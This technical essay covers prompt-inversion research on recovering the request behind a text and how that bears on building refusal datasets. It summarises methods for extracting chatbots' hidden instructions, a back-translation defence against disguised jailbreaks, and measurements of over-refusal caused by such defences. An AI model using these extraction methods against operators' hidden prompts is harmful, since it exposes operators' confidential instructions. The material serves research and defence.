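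From 64 texts, it recovered 21.1 per cent of 1,000 held-out prompts exactly for the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 41.0 per cent for the base version. When the researchers reran the method from *Language Model Inversion*, it recovered 26.6 per cent for the chat version and 28.5 per cent for the base version from one full list of probabilities. The texts were therefore somewhat less useful than the list for the chat model, but considerably more useful for the base model. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the versions differ because base models tend to repeat their prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it.

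Multiple answers are useful only if they differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced the BLEU score for the chat model from 56.9 to 45.0. Additional answers helped up to 64, but increasing the number to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. This plateau would be expected if the remaining candidates were equivalent requests, which no number of texts can separate. It may also have occurred because the researchers had trained the reverse model on exactly 64 answers per prompt.

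Some parts of a prompt may not affect any of the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe hidden instructions that make a chatbot act as a historical analyst, and switch to a futuristic technologist if the user types "CHANGE". Unless someone types that word, the chatbot answers only as the historical analyst, and a reverse model will recover only half of the instructions.

### From a few texts or one

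*Reverse Prompt Engineering* requires only five answers and no training. Li and Klabjan had GPT-3.5 propose five prompts that could have produced the answers, then ran each proposal and measured how many words its new answer shared with the originals. GPT-3.5 described the differences and revised the proposals accordingly. After five rounds and about 230 queries, the method returned the proposal whose answer overlapped most with the originals.

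The researchers had started with a simpler version, in which GPT-3.5 inferred the prompt from one answer. In their example, the prompt had asked for start-up ideas, but the inferred prompt also included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which all came from the answer. With five answers to compare, the model left out the details that varied between them. A dataset builder with only one letter about a barking dog can't make this comparison, so an inferred request is likely to include too many of the letter's details.

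A single answer is sometimes enough to recover the exact prompt. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the forward model, which produces answers from prompts, to recover prompts as well. A small trained encoder converts the answer into internal representations, which the forward model takes as input in place of words and uses to write out the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar representations to different answers to the same prompt, which reduces the influence of accidental details. It then learns from pairs of answers and prompts.

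The method, Inv2A, requires access to the forward model's weights. The researchers tested it on the chat version of Llama-2 7B with 500 prompts from each of eight instruction datasets. Given one answer per prompt, it recovered 10.4 per cent of the prompts exactly. In the same test, output2prompt recovered 4.0 per cent, and GPT-4o recovered 4.3 per cent with four worked examples in its prompt. Ye and colleagues note that recovery is worse when several prompts lead to the same output. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to "2".

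Suhail and colleagues trained a reverse model, which predicts the previous token instead of the next one. In their method, PTP, the forward model generates a 256-token passage from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers reversed the order of the tokens in these passages and trained the reverse model on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned it on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, with answers from the forward model. To recover a prompt, the reverse model reads the answer from end to start, then predicts the tokens that came before it.

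They tested PTP on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chatbot, as the forward model. They report an exact match of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6. These figures cannot both follow the usual definitions. A prompt recovered exactly has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of exact matches. The 64.8 is therefore not comparable with Inv2A's 10.4. The method evidently recovered many prompts almost word for word, since its BLEU score was 63.1 and many guesses scored close to 100. But the prompts selected for fine-tuning were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the result depended heavily on fine-tuning with those prompts. When the researchers used 30,000 prompts from the *Language Model Inversion* collection instead of the 400 from ShareGPT, BLEU on the ShareGPT test fell to 25.8.

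### High scores for poor guesses

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Zhang and colleagues included a simple baseline, in which a general-purpose language model saw two examples of answers with their prompts and then guessed a third prompt. For Llama-2 7B Chat, they report these scores:

| Method | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with two examples | 94.1 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
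| Reverse model using probabilities | 93.5 | 53.4 | 26.6 |
| Output2prompt, 64 texts | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1 |

The baseline scores slightly higher than the reverse model that uses probabilities on cosine similarity, but its exact-match rate is less than a sixth as high. Judging by its standard error, the baseline's 4 per cent is about two prompts out of 50. The ranking of PTP and output2prompt also depends on the metric. Suhail and colleagues report a BLEU score of 63.1 for PTP and 40.6 for the best-trained version of output2prompt, but cosine similarities of 86.1 and 89.4 respectively.

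Zhang and colleagues defend cosine similarity because someone copying a chatbot needs a prompt that works like the original, even if the wording differs. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it assumes that the embedding model measures whether prompts work the same way. Li and Klabjan scored the same recovered prompts with two OpenAI embedding models and got averages of 90.1 and 71.2, so the meaning of a given score depends on the model. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because its scores are nearly always very high.

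Scores from a language model judge also leave it unclear how much of a prompt has been recovered. For longer hidden instructions of the kind that chatbot operators write, Ye and colleagues report a score of 94.2 from GPT-4o, but exact matches for only two prompts out of 500 (0.4 per cent). Both figures may be accurate, since a guess can convey a chatbot's general role without matching any of its instructions exactly. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned output2prompt on a set of role-playing instructions, its cosine similarity on that set rose from 83.9 to 92.0, but the share of guesses that GPT-4o rated as functionally similar fell from 77.2 to 54.5 per cent. They attribute this to noise in the judge's decisions.

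A 2024 contest showed how well a guess can score without using the text at all. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, gave entrants an original text and a version rewritten by Google's Gemma model, and asked them to recover the instruction Gemma had followed, such as "Convert this into a sea shanty". The organisers scored each guess by cubed cosine similarity. *01 Business Understanding*, part of one competitor's public notes, explains that cubing reduces the overly high scores that wrong answers get when embeddings are compared.

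Cubing the scores did not stop competitors from doing well with a "mean prompt", a fixed sentence submitted for every text. *Iteration 9. Mean prompt optimization* (2024) reports one that scored 0.63 by early April. The same competitor's *Solution Summary* gives 0.62 for a language model fine-tuned on the competitor's own examples. That difference is within the uncertainty of a score, which the notes put at around 0.02. *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery*, on clist.by, lists 0.71 for second place and 0.63 for 468th. Taking cube roots gives cosine similarities of about 0.89 and 0.86, so the second-place entry beat a sentence that ignored the text by only about 0.03.

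Many entrants combined the two approaches. *Iteration 10. Fine-tune on high quality data* reports that adding the fixed sentence to a model's guesses raised the score to 0.66. In *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, a team that finished with 0.657 says it also appended generic prompts "to game the metric". Reports of cosine similarity for inferred requests should therefore include a fixed sentence's score on the same data.

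Another result from the contest suggests that testing on inferred prompts can overstate how well a model recovers real ones. In *Iteration 07 pause and analysis*, the competitor reports a score of 0.81 when GPT-4 had inferred both the training and the test prompts. On the contest's true prompts, the competitor's models were scoring between about 0.5 and 0.63. A likely explanation is that a language model can predict another model's guesses more easily than the organisers' actual prompts, though the two sets of texts may have differed in other ways.

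### From test prompts to texts found in the world

The test closest to a safety dataset uses prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contains a lot of toxic content. None of the three reverse models below was trained on this data. All three use T5-base to recover prompts given to the chat version of Llama-2 7B, and the figures show the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

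| Method | Input to the reverse model | Prompts like the training data | Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion* | Probabilities for one token | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1 | 13.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 texts | 21.1 | 1.2 |

Nazir and colleagues ran the last of these tests themselves. Part of the drop may come from refusals, since a chatbot that declines a harmful request tends to write much the same thing whatever the request was. PILS did better on the same prompts with the base version of the model, which was not trained to refuse, recovering 35.4 per cent. A dataset builder would not have this problem, because a harmful text is not a refusal, but would have only one text instead of 64, and no probabilities.

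Prompts that differ from the training data are hard to recover even when they are harmless. On ShareGPT prompts, output2prompt had almost no exact matches and a BLEU score of 2.5. For PTP, 400 examples from the right source raised its score more than 30,000 from another. A few hundred real harmful requests, each paired with the text it produced, might therefore be more useful for training than a very large set of ordinary instructions.

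A general-purpose model may also do better on unfamiliar prompts than a small specialised one. Ye and colleagues tested one-answer recovery on the Anthropic prompts, this time with Llama-2 13B as the forward model. Output2prompt recovered 0.75 per cent of the prompts exactly, GPT-4o with four examples 6.15 per cent, and Inv2A 6.3 per cent. GPT-4o's result is encouraging for builders, who usually have a large model write their inferred requests. GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably guess better, within the limit that Fano's inequality sets.

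All of these experiments had a known forward model, and most of the reverse models had trained on its answers. Performance fell when the answers came from a different model. Output2prompt's exact matches fell from 21.1 per cent on Llama-2 Chat to 9.0 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 6.1 per cent on Gemma 2B. PILS's performance fell more, probably because it had learned to use peculiarities of one model's probabilities. Its token F1 dropped from 84 on Llama-2 Chat to 38 on Mistral 7B, where output2prompt still scored 61. PTP's BLEU score fell from 63 to 17 when its Qwen-based reverse model was given answers from Llama-2. A builder who works with web texts usually has no known forward model to train on.

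Every text in these tests had a prompt, so the scores don't measure how often a method would invent a request for a text that nobody had asked for. Recovery is also weaker for longer prompts and hidden instructions. PILS scored only 8 to 11 BLEU on operators' instructions before fine-tuning, compared with 79 on the short prompts it had trained for. Recovering the request behind a harmful text that came out of a long conversation would probably be closer to recovering operators' instructions.

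The ability to recover a text's subject and the general kind of request behind it does seem to carry over. With one answer per prompt, Inv2A's guesses scored 74.5 with GPT-4o as judge, although only a tenth were exact. But none of these experiments separately measured how often a guess got the purpose right, and the safety label often depends on the purpose.

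## Writing the inferred request

Dataset builders usually have a model write a request for each text rather than calculating a posterior over requests. They then discard the pairs that look wrong and sometimes edit the request or the text until the two fit. Each of these steps favours some requests over others, often unintentionally.

### Training a reverse model

Li and colleagues trained their reverse model on pairs of instructions and responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to produce each instruction from its response. The reverse model then wrote instructions for passages that followed headings on web pages.

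Another model, trained on the same pairs in the usual direction, graded the results on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a new model on the best pairs, had it grade everything again, and trained the final model on the pairs selected in this second round.

Without this grading, the method did not work. The largest LLaMA model, trained on the pairs that passed the strictest grading plus the human-written ones, beat text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, in 83.7 per cent of comparisons. LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 carefully chosen human examples, beat it in 62.7 per cent. The grader did not have to be very accurate. Li and colleagues compared its choices with an expert's on 250 examples and found that it selected many pairs the expert did not consider good, but training on its selection still helped.

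Grading also selected for shorter requests. The instructions averaged 352 characters before grading, 206 among the 195,043 pairs that passed a looser threshold, and 115 among those that passed the strictest one. The human instructions averaged 148. A filter like this acts as a second prior, because it makes some types of request rarer in the finished dataset whether or not people make them.

The first prior comes from the training pairs. A reverse model learns the posterior that holds for the pairs it has seen, so its prior is how often each kind of request occurs among them. Li and colleagues used the opening turns of highly rated English conversations with a helpful assistant. A model trained on these has seen few requests for threats, and would probably suggest something more ordinary when given a threatening letter. (Safer-Instruct's reverse model has the same design.)

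### Instructing a general model

A simpler method is to ask a capable model for the request. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) does this with a one-sentence prompt: "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." The paper uses the inferred instructions to grade answers. If a model reads only the answer and infers an instruction close to the real one, the answer was probably on topic.

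They tested this on a benchmark with four answers to each instruction, one of them better than the rest. Thirteen small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, inferred an instruction from each answer, and the method chose the answer whose inferred instruction shared the most words with the real one. Choosing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The method was right 59.6 per cent of the time on the part of the benchmark that tests whether answers stay on topic, but only 27.9 per cent on factual accuracy, 27.2 per cent on mathematics and 23.3 per cent on following precise instructions. The inferred instructions, at least when compared by shared words, reflected the topic well but revealed almost nothing about whether an answer had met its constraints. Larger models would probably infer more.

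Training on plain guesses lowered benchmark scores in two comparisons. *HSS-Synth* reran an earlier method, LongForm, in which a general model writes an instruction for each web document and the document serves as the answer. Training on these pairs lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, from 50.7 to 37.6 across 16 benchmarks. *CAIR* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 back-translated pairs to train a version of Llama-3-8B that could already follow instructions. The model's score on FollowBench, a test with up to five constraints per instruction, fell from 41.0 to 21.2, and its answers on another benchmark became almost three times as long.

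The inferred requests may not have caused either result, because in both cases the model also learned to write like a web page. *HSS-Synth* found that its source documents differed greatly from the answers a model would give to the same instructions. Refusal data avoids this problem because the model does not learn to produce the source text.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the requests separately from that of the texts. They took 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets, discarded the answers, and had one chatbot answer them all. Models trained on the back-translated instructions did worse than those trained on what people had typed to ChatGPT, but better than those trained on instructions that a model had made up without a source text. Basing a request on a real text therefore seems to help.

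Longer directions can also help. *HSS-Synth* replaces the one-line request to guess the instruction with a template that specifies what the instruction must contain. With the template, the average score rose from LongForm's 37.6 to 51.3, about the same as the untrained base model's. Discarding pairs whose instruction did not lead back to the document raised the score to 55.2.

### Adding constraints from the text

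A guess such as "Write a blog post on French cuisine" omits most of what is particular about the text. Qi and colleagues restore some of it by constraint back-translation, which starts with an existing instruction and response:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reads both and lists constraints that the response already meets. Its prompt includes 13 common types as examples, which the researchers drew up after looking at 200 real ChatGPT conversations.
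2. The same model checks each constraint against the response and drops any that the response does not meet.
3. Simple programs write six types of constraint that a model is likely to get wrong. For length, a program counts the words and asks for a range that contains the count, such as 250 to 400 words for a text of 312.
4. Another program removes near-duplicates, then draws six to eight constraints at random and adds them to the instruction in random order.

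Qi and colleagues read 50 of the results and found few errors, because the model wrote the constraints to fit an existing text. A model can detect that a text has no bullet points more easily than it can write a good text under eight constraints, so the finished pairs are more consistent than if a model had answered the longer instruction.

The benefit appears to depend on what the model can already do. Qi and colleagues reported their large gain for a model with no instruction training. When Liu and colleagues used the same data on their Llama model, which already had instruction training, its FollowBench score fell from 41.0 to 39.9.

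Liu and colleagues instead choose constraints based on what the model they intend to train fails to do. A general model writes an initial instruction for a web document, and the smaller model being trained answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the document and identifies one thing the document does that the answer does not. That becomes a constraint, the smaller model tries again, and the process repeats up to five times. The general model then writes a new answer to the full instruction. Training on 10,000 such examples raised the FollowBench score from 41.0 to 50.7. Some of the gain may come from the new answers, which a much larger model wrote.

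This procedure also has a statistical advantage that Liu and colleagues do not mention. The judge compares the document with an unprompted attempt and finds features that the smaller model did not produce by default. Uncommon features like these are better evidence of what someone asked for than common ones. Constraints drawn at random will include many that almost any answer would meet.

Neither method estimates whether a user would have stated the constraint. If someone writes a restaurant complaint in short sentences because he is furious, a constraint back-translator will still generate an instruction to use short sentences. Both methods were designed to train models to follow instructions, and invented constraints work as well as real ones for that purpose. In refusal data, however, each added constraint makes the request less like something a person would type.

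### Changing the text to fit the request

In their back-and-forth translation, Nguyen and colleagues change the document to fit the inferred instruction. They infer instructions much as Li did and keep only the 13.6 per cent of pairs that a grading model gives the top score. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrites each document as an answer to its instruction, and is told to copy where possible and to try not to add facts.

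They tested filtering and rewriting separately. The scores below are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, not rewritten | 71.7 | 87.4 |
| Rewritten, not filtered | 73.4 | 90.5 |
| Filtered and rewritten | 74.4 | 91.7 |

A bad match between text and request therefore matters less if a model can repair it afterwards. The improvement did not come only from having a good chatbot write the answers. When the same chatbot answered 25,600 of the instructions without seeing the documents, the model trained on its answers won 87.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 90.2 per cent for the model trained on rewritten documents. The method does not help every model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, back-and-forth data raised Llama's FollowBench score by 3.6 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's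 by 2.4.

Rewriting can also add content that was not in the original text. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the original is a single sentence announcing that Apple has completed its purchase of Shazam, a music app. The reverse model inferred a request for a press release. The rewritten version is several paragraphs long and includes quotes from the chief executives of both companies, although the original contains no quotes.

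In a related last step, *HSS-Synth* gives a model the inferred instruction and the source document. The model answers the instruction, and where the two conflict, it follows the instruction rather than the document. This step raised the average score from 55.2 to 57.8.

This is of little use for a dataset of refusals. If a builder keeps the harmful text as an example of a bad reply, having a chatbot rewrite it would make it fit the request better, but would also replace a real harmful text with a chatbot's imitation.

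### Regularization

All these methods choose one request from the many that fit the text, so they all rely on a preference that the text does not supply. The standard way to handle an ill-posed problem in mathematics is to add such a preference deliberately, which is called regularization.

The best-known form carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. If x is the unknown cause, y the data and A the forward model, Tikhonov regularization chooses the x that minimizes

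‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²

The first term measures how badly x explains the data. The second penalizes large values of x, and the number λ sets how much this penalty counts.

In the economists' example, suppose the data reveal only that a − b = 2. Tikhonov's formula is then (a − b − 2)² + λ(a² + b²), and its solution approaches a = 1 and b = −1 as λ shrinks towards zero. Because the data determine only the difference, the sum of zero comes entirely from the preference for small numbers, and a different preference would give a different sum.

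For requests, the corresponding rule is to choose the request that maximizes

log p(text | request) + w log p(request)

The weight w has the same role as λ. A builder could calculate the likelihood by giving a language model the request and adding up the log-probabilities it assigns to each token of the text. The builder could calculate the prior the same way, using a model trained on real requests.

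Here is an invented example with two candidate requests for the same restaurant review.

| Request | Log-likelihood | Log-prior | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this text", followed by the text | −2 | −420 | −2 | −422 |
| "Write an angry restaurant review" | −310 | −25 | −310 | −335 |

With w = 0, only the likelihood counts, and the copying request scores higher by 308. With w = 1, the ordinary request scores higher by 87. The scores are equal when −2 − 420w = −310 − 25w, which gives w = 308/395, or about 0.78. Above that value, the copying request scores lower because it has to contain the whole review, and hardly anyone would type that particular review into a chatbot. Including the review makes the text almost certain given the request, but makes the request itself improbable.

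At w = 1, the score equals the log posterior plus a constant, so the rule picks the request with the highest posterior probability. Other weights make sense when the builder trusts one model less than the other. A builder who has some texts with known requests can try several values of w and keep the one that recovers those requests best.

The link between regularization and Bayes' rule is general. Tikhonov's formula gives the most probable x if the prior for x and the errors in the data both follow bell curves. Andrew Stuart's survey *Inverse problems: A Bayesian perspective* (2010) treats the Bayesian approach as a form of regularization that describes all the possible solutions and their relative probabilities, whereas Tikhonov's formula returns only one. Researchers who use the Bayesian approach also have to state their assumptions, because they must write down the prior.

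In all the methods described so far in this section, the prior is implicit in the training pairs, in the wording of an instruction such as "most plausibly", or in what the grading model scores highly. Any detail of a request that the text leaves open comes from this prior.

An inferred request may explain the text well and read naturally, yet state a purpose only because it is the most common one in the reverse model's training data. Image reconstruction can fail in the same way. PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, sharpens a pixelated photograph of a face by searching for a realistic face that matches the photograph when pixelated. Given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. The face fit every pixel of the input, but the features that made it the wrong person came from the program's model of what faces usually look like.

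### Whose requests form the prior

*FineInstructions* comes closest to using an explicit prior. It starts with about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and other sources. A small model turns these into templates by replacing the specific parts of each query with labelled blanks, as in "Compare and contrast" followed by two blanks. For each document, a search finds templates that the document could answer, and another model fills in the blanks. The search also draws simple and complex templates in the proportions found in real conversations with chatbots.

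The result still depends heavily on the choice of sources. About half of the finished instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of questions from Google searches, and about 27 per cent from questions on Reddit. Only about 15 per cent come from the two main sets of chatbot conversations. People often phrase a search differently from a request to a chatbot, so this prior may work better for a text that answers a factual question than for one that resembles a letter or a story.

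The prior has a more serious gap for harmful texts, because the developers used an automatic filter to remove harmful queries before making the templates. That was sensible for their purpose, but a builder who borrowed the templates would start from a collection with almost no harmful requests. Given a harmful text, the method would tend to find either a harmless request or none.

Adding harmful requests from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would fill the gap with requests from a different population. Their requests show what people type when trying to break a model, which may not be what a stalker types. Here too, a few hundred real requests from the right kind of user would probably be more useful than millions of others.

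### One best guess or several samples

Wang and colleagues use only the most probable instruction. They justify this by assuming that the posterior has a sharp peak when the answer contains enough detail, and report that they found no case in their data where different instructions had the same response. That finding is weak support for the assumption, because two requests can explain a text equally well even if only one of them is in the dataset.

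The most probable request can also have an improbable purpose. Suppose one blunt request for a threat has a posterior probability of 0.20, and sixteen differently worded requests for a scene in a novel have 0.05 each. The request for a threat is the best single guess, but the requests for a scene total 0.80, so the text is four times as likely to have been written for a novel. To find the more probable purpose, a builder has to add up the probabilities of all the requests that share it.

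Sampling preserves more of this information. Suhail and colleagues obtain several prompts for one response by rerunning their reverse model with different settings for how often it picks less probable tokens. Nguyen and colleagues ask for "the most likely question" but have the model pick words partly at random, so they collect samples too. A builder can sort twenty samples by purpose and see whether they agree. Agreement is only as informative as the prior, though, because a reverse model whose training data had no requests from novelists would propose twenty requests for real threats.

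### How specific the request should be

Another candidate for the restaurant example is "Write a furious one-star review of an Italian restaurant where the waiter spilled wine on me." Suppose it has a log-likelihood of −255 and a log-prior of −60. Compared with the vaguer request, the extra detail raises the log-likelihood by 55 and lowers the log-prior by 35, so at w = 1 the detailed request scores 20 higher. The copying request now scores highest when w is below about 0.70, the detailed one from there to about 1.57, and the vague one above that. The weight therefore also controls how specific the inferred request is. A detail belongs in the request if it raises the log-likelihood by more than w times the amount it lowers the log-prior.

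*HSS-Synth* uses a fixed template. The inferred instruction must state the text's field, genre, structure, narrative voice and length, list the essential points and key data, and keep important people, events, concepts and terms "with exactness". In one example, the source is a short piece about a self-help method called Heart IQ. The inferred instruction is for an essay of about 413 tokens, or 2,130 characters, that starts with the consequences of a closed heart, compares the method's four skills to the legs of a stool, and covers a process called "Tracking".

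This rule suits *HSS-Synth*, which needs instructions that lead back to the document. It amounts to a small w in the formula. It raises the likelihood but makes the request very improbable, because people don't usually specify an essay's length to the nearest ten characters.

The rule would work especially badly for harmful texts that give information. Someone who asks how to forge an invoice usually does not know how, but a request written by this rule would already list the steps. A model trained to refuse such requests might learn to refuse only when the steps are present, and still answer a short question without them. The harmful details would also end up in the request half of the dataset, where a builder might not think to look for them.

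The template also requires a persona, inferred from the text's stance and emotional tone. This is a reasonable way to add variety for an essay. But in a threatening letter from a novel, the tone belongs to a character, so the persona would probably describe a man who wants to frighten his former partner. A rule meant to govern style would then determine the purpose of the request, and therefore its safety label.

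A builder can avoid some of these problems by writing requests at several levels of detail, matching the proportions found in real requests. *FineInstructions* does this with its simple and complex templates, though for ordinary queries.

### Ties, and texts that nobody requested

When two requests have almost the same score, the choice between them hardly affects the accuracy of any one guess, but it can greatly affect the makeup of the dataset. Suppose a builder has 10,000 letters, each with a 51 per cent chance of being a real threat and a 49 per cent chance of being fiction. If the builder always chooses the more probable purpose, the dataset will contain 10,000 threats and no fiction, and about 4,900 of the guesses will be wrong. If the builder instead picks at random according to the probabilities, about 5,000 will be wrong, but the dataset will have close to the right proportions.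 Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the most harmful reading, also turns uncertainty about each text into a skew across the dataset.

It may be better not to choose between equally plausible requests. Where only the purpose is in doubt, a builder could write both requests for the same text, pairing the request for a real threat with a refusal and the novelist's request with help. Neither pair would be presented as a record of what happened, and together they would show the model that the answer depends on the stated purpose. The builder could also leave the purpose out of the request. This is faithful to the text, but someone must then decide how a model should treat a request that gives no reason.

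A reverse model should also be able to return no instruction. Most of the methods described here generate an instruction for every text and rely on a later filter to remove the bad ones. *FineInstructions* lets the model decline earlier. In about 5 per cent of the training examples for the model that fills in the templates, the correct output is "null" because the document and the template do not fit. This teaches the model not to force a match, but a "null" shows only that one template does not fit the document, not whether anyone had asked for the document.

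To allow for unprompted text, the builder would have to include "nobody asked for this" among the candidates, with its own prior and likelihood. The likelihood would be the probability that a person writing unprompted would produce the text. The prior would depend on where the text was found, and would be close to one for a forum post from 2009, years before chatbots of this kind existed.

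## Checking an inferred request against the text

In a round-trip check, a builder infers a request from a text, then tests whether that request would lead to something like the original. The builder can measure this by the probability of the original text given the inferred request, by the similarity of a newly generated text to the original, or by a judge model's rating of the pair.

### Likelihood, a new text or a judge

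Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the average log-likelihood of the text's first N tokens:

l = (1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | request, earlier tokens)

The average log probability is zero if the request makes every token certain, and it falls as the tokens become less likely. Suppose a letter's first four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 under a request for a note about a barking dog. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −2.30, so the average is −1.15. Under a request for a cake recipe, the same tokens might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, which gives an average of −3.05. A threshold of −2 would keep the first request and reject the second.

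Averaging prevents long texts from failing just because they are long, but it also makes large differences look small. Over 150 tokens, a difference of 0.1 in the average means the text is about 3.3 million times as probable under one request as under the other. The average therefore works as a rough test of whether a request fits at all, but a builder comparing two requests for the same text should use the total.

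The second method is to have a model answer the inferred request and compare the new text with the original, as *HSS-Synth* does. This works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But even the correct request for a short story will usually produce a different story each time. A builder can allow for this by generating several texts from the inferred request and checking whether the original resembles them about as much as they resemble one another.

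Asking a judge model whether the request and the text match is simpler, but small models do it badly. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested a method that infers an instruction from an answer and compares it with the real one. They also had the same 13 small models judge the answers directly. On the questions about staying on topic, the best judging method picked the right answer out of four 27.3 per cent of the time, when chance would give 25 per cent. Inferring the instruction scored 59.6 per cent. With GPT-4.1, judging scored 73.4 per cent and inferring the instruction 75.0 per cent, so a current large model should be a reasonable judge of whether a request and a text are about the same thing.

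The second method can fail on harmful texts because a model with refusal training may refuse the correct request, and the new text will then be nothing like the original. Refusal training affects the likelihood less. Suppose it reduces the probability of the text's first token to one in a million but leaves the later tokens about as predictable as before, because they follow the start of a compliant answer. The first token then lowers the average log-probability of a 150-token text by only about 0.09, though it would lower that of a 10-token text by about 1.4. A builder who wants to generate new texts needs a model without refusal training.

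### A filter that guesses the request

Wang, Bai and colleagues made use of these refusals. Their method, the back-translation defence, was meant to stop users from disguising harmful requests to get past a chatbot's refusals. They tested it in 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B, all of which are now obsolete. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a standard refusal.
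2. If the chatbot complies, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request.
3. The system calculates the average log-likelihood of the answer's first 150 tokens given the guess. If this is not above a threshold, the system ignores the guess and returns the answer.
4. If the guess passes, the chatbot answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

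The user chooses the wording of the prompt but has less control over the answer, so a guess based on the answer tends to be a plain version of the request. In one example, the disguised request was for a plan to steal from a charity, and the second model guessed "Steal from a high-value target." The part of the answer that the researchers print doesn't mention a charity, so the model could hardly have recovered that detail. The chatbot refused the guess even without it.

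The second model's instructions include "If there are multiple possible requests, give the most harmful one". In the invented example of the letter to a former partner, the probability of a real threat was only 0.13, but a model following this instruction would choose the threat every time.

Refusing can be sensible for a filter when the probability of a real threat is 0.13. It is the better choice on average if helping someone make a real threat is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a person with a legitimate purpose. The filter also uses the guess only to decide whether to release one answer, and doesn't keep it as a record of what the user wanted.

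The same instruction skews a dataset, as any fixed rule for breaking ties does. Given 10,000 such letters, it would produce 10,000 requests for real threats, although only about 1,300 of the letters came from such a request. It would also encourage the model to find a sinister request behind a harmless text, such as a burglar's question behind an article on how locks work.

### What the likelihood filter caught

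Wang, Bai and colleagues added the likelihood test because the second model sometimes guessed a request that did not match the answer, which made the system refuse harmless prompts. They measured the test's effect on Vicuna-13B. The defence rate below is the percentage of 50 disguised harmful requests that failed to get a fully harmful answer, one that a GPT-4 judge scored 10 out of 10. Quality is GPT-4's average score, also out of 10, for answers to 80 harmless prompts.

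| Setting | Defence rate | Quality on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Defence without a likelihood filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold of −2 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Threshold of −1 | 90% | 6.40 |

The researchers chose the threshold of −2, which recovered a third of the lost quality without letting any more harmful answers through. So some of the guesses that caused unnecessary refusals must have fitted the answer badly enough for a simple likelihood test to catch them. The stricter threshold gained only another 0.06 points of quality, which could easily be chance, and let through two more harmful answers.

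The defence returns either the original answer or a refusal, so any real loss of quality comes from refusals. If GPT-4 gave each refusal the minimum score of 1, and the answers they replaced were of average quality, the system refused about 12 per cent of the time without the filter and about 8 per cent with it.

These refusals are a poor guide to how often the second model guessed wrong. Many wrong guesses could have gone unnoticed, because a wrong guess has no effect if the chatbot answers it normally. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the chatbot and Vicuna-13B still guessing the requests, quality fell only from 8.71 to 8.60, even without a likelihood filter. Some refusals may also have been unrelated to the guesses. The system counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, which included "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A harmless answer containing one of these phrases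 would have triggered a refusal before the second model had guessed anything, and no likelihood filter could prevent that.

Quality is also an indirect measure of over-refusal, since it depends on how good the other answers were and how harshly the judge scored each refusal, as well as on the number of refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures over-refusal directly, as the percentage of safe prompts that a model fully or partly refuses. It uses 1,000 ordinary prompts and 200 safe prompts that contain sensitive words. The defences it tests consistently refused a larger share of the prompts with sensitive words. The 80 harmless prompts in the Vicuna experiment were a general test of answer quality, so they probably understate how often the defence would refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

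Later tests on newer models had mixed results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, found that the back-translation defence raised the average defence rate against disguised requests from 31.0 to 85.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 12.3 to 75.1 per cent on Mistral-7B. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, used the defence to detect harmful prompts in five general collections. Its F1 score, calculated here on flagged prompts instead of tokens, ranged from 45.7 to 78.5 across eight models. Asking the same models directly whether each prompt was harmful scored between 82.9 and 86.7. Guessing the request from the answer can help when the user has disguised the prompt, but in general it is worse than reading the prompt, which a dataset builder who has only the text cannot do.

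### Several guesses instead of the worst one

A filter can also count how many of several guesses are harmful. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues did this in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024), using time-reversed language models, which predict a request from its response. One version was an ordinary model that they instructed to write a question for a given answer. They trained another from scratch on text in reverse order, much as Suhail and colleagues later did for PTP.

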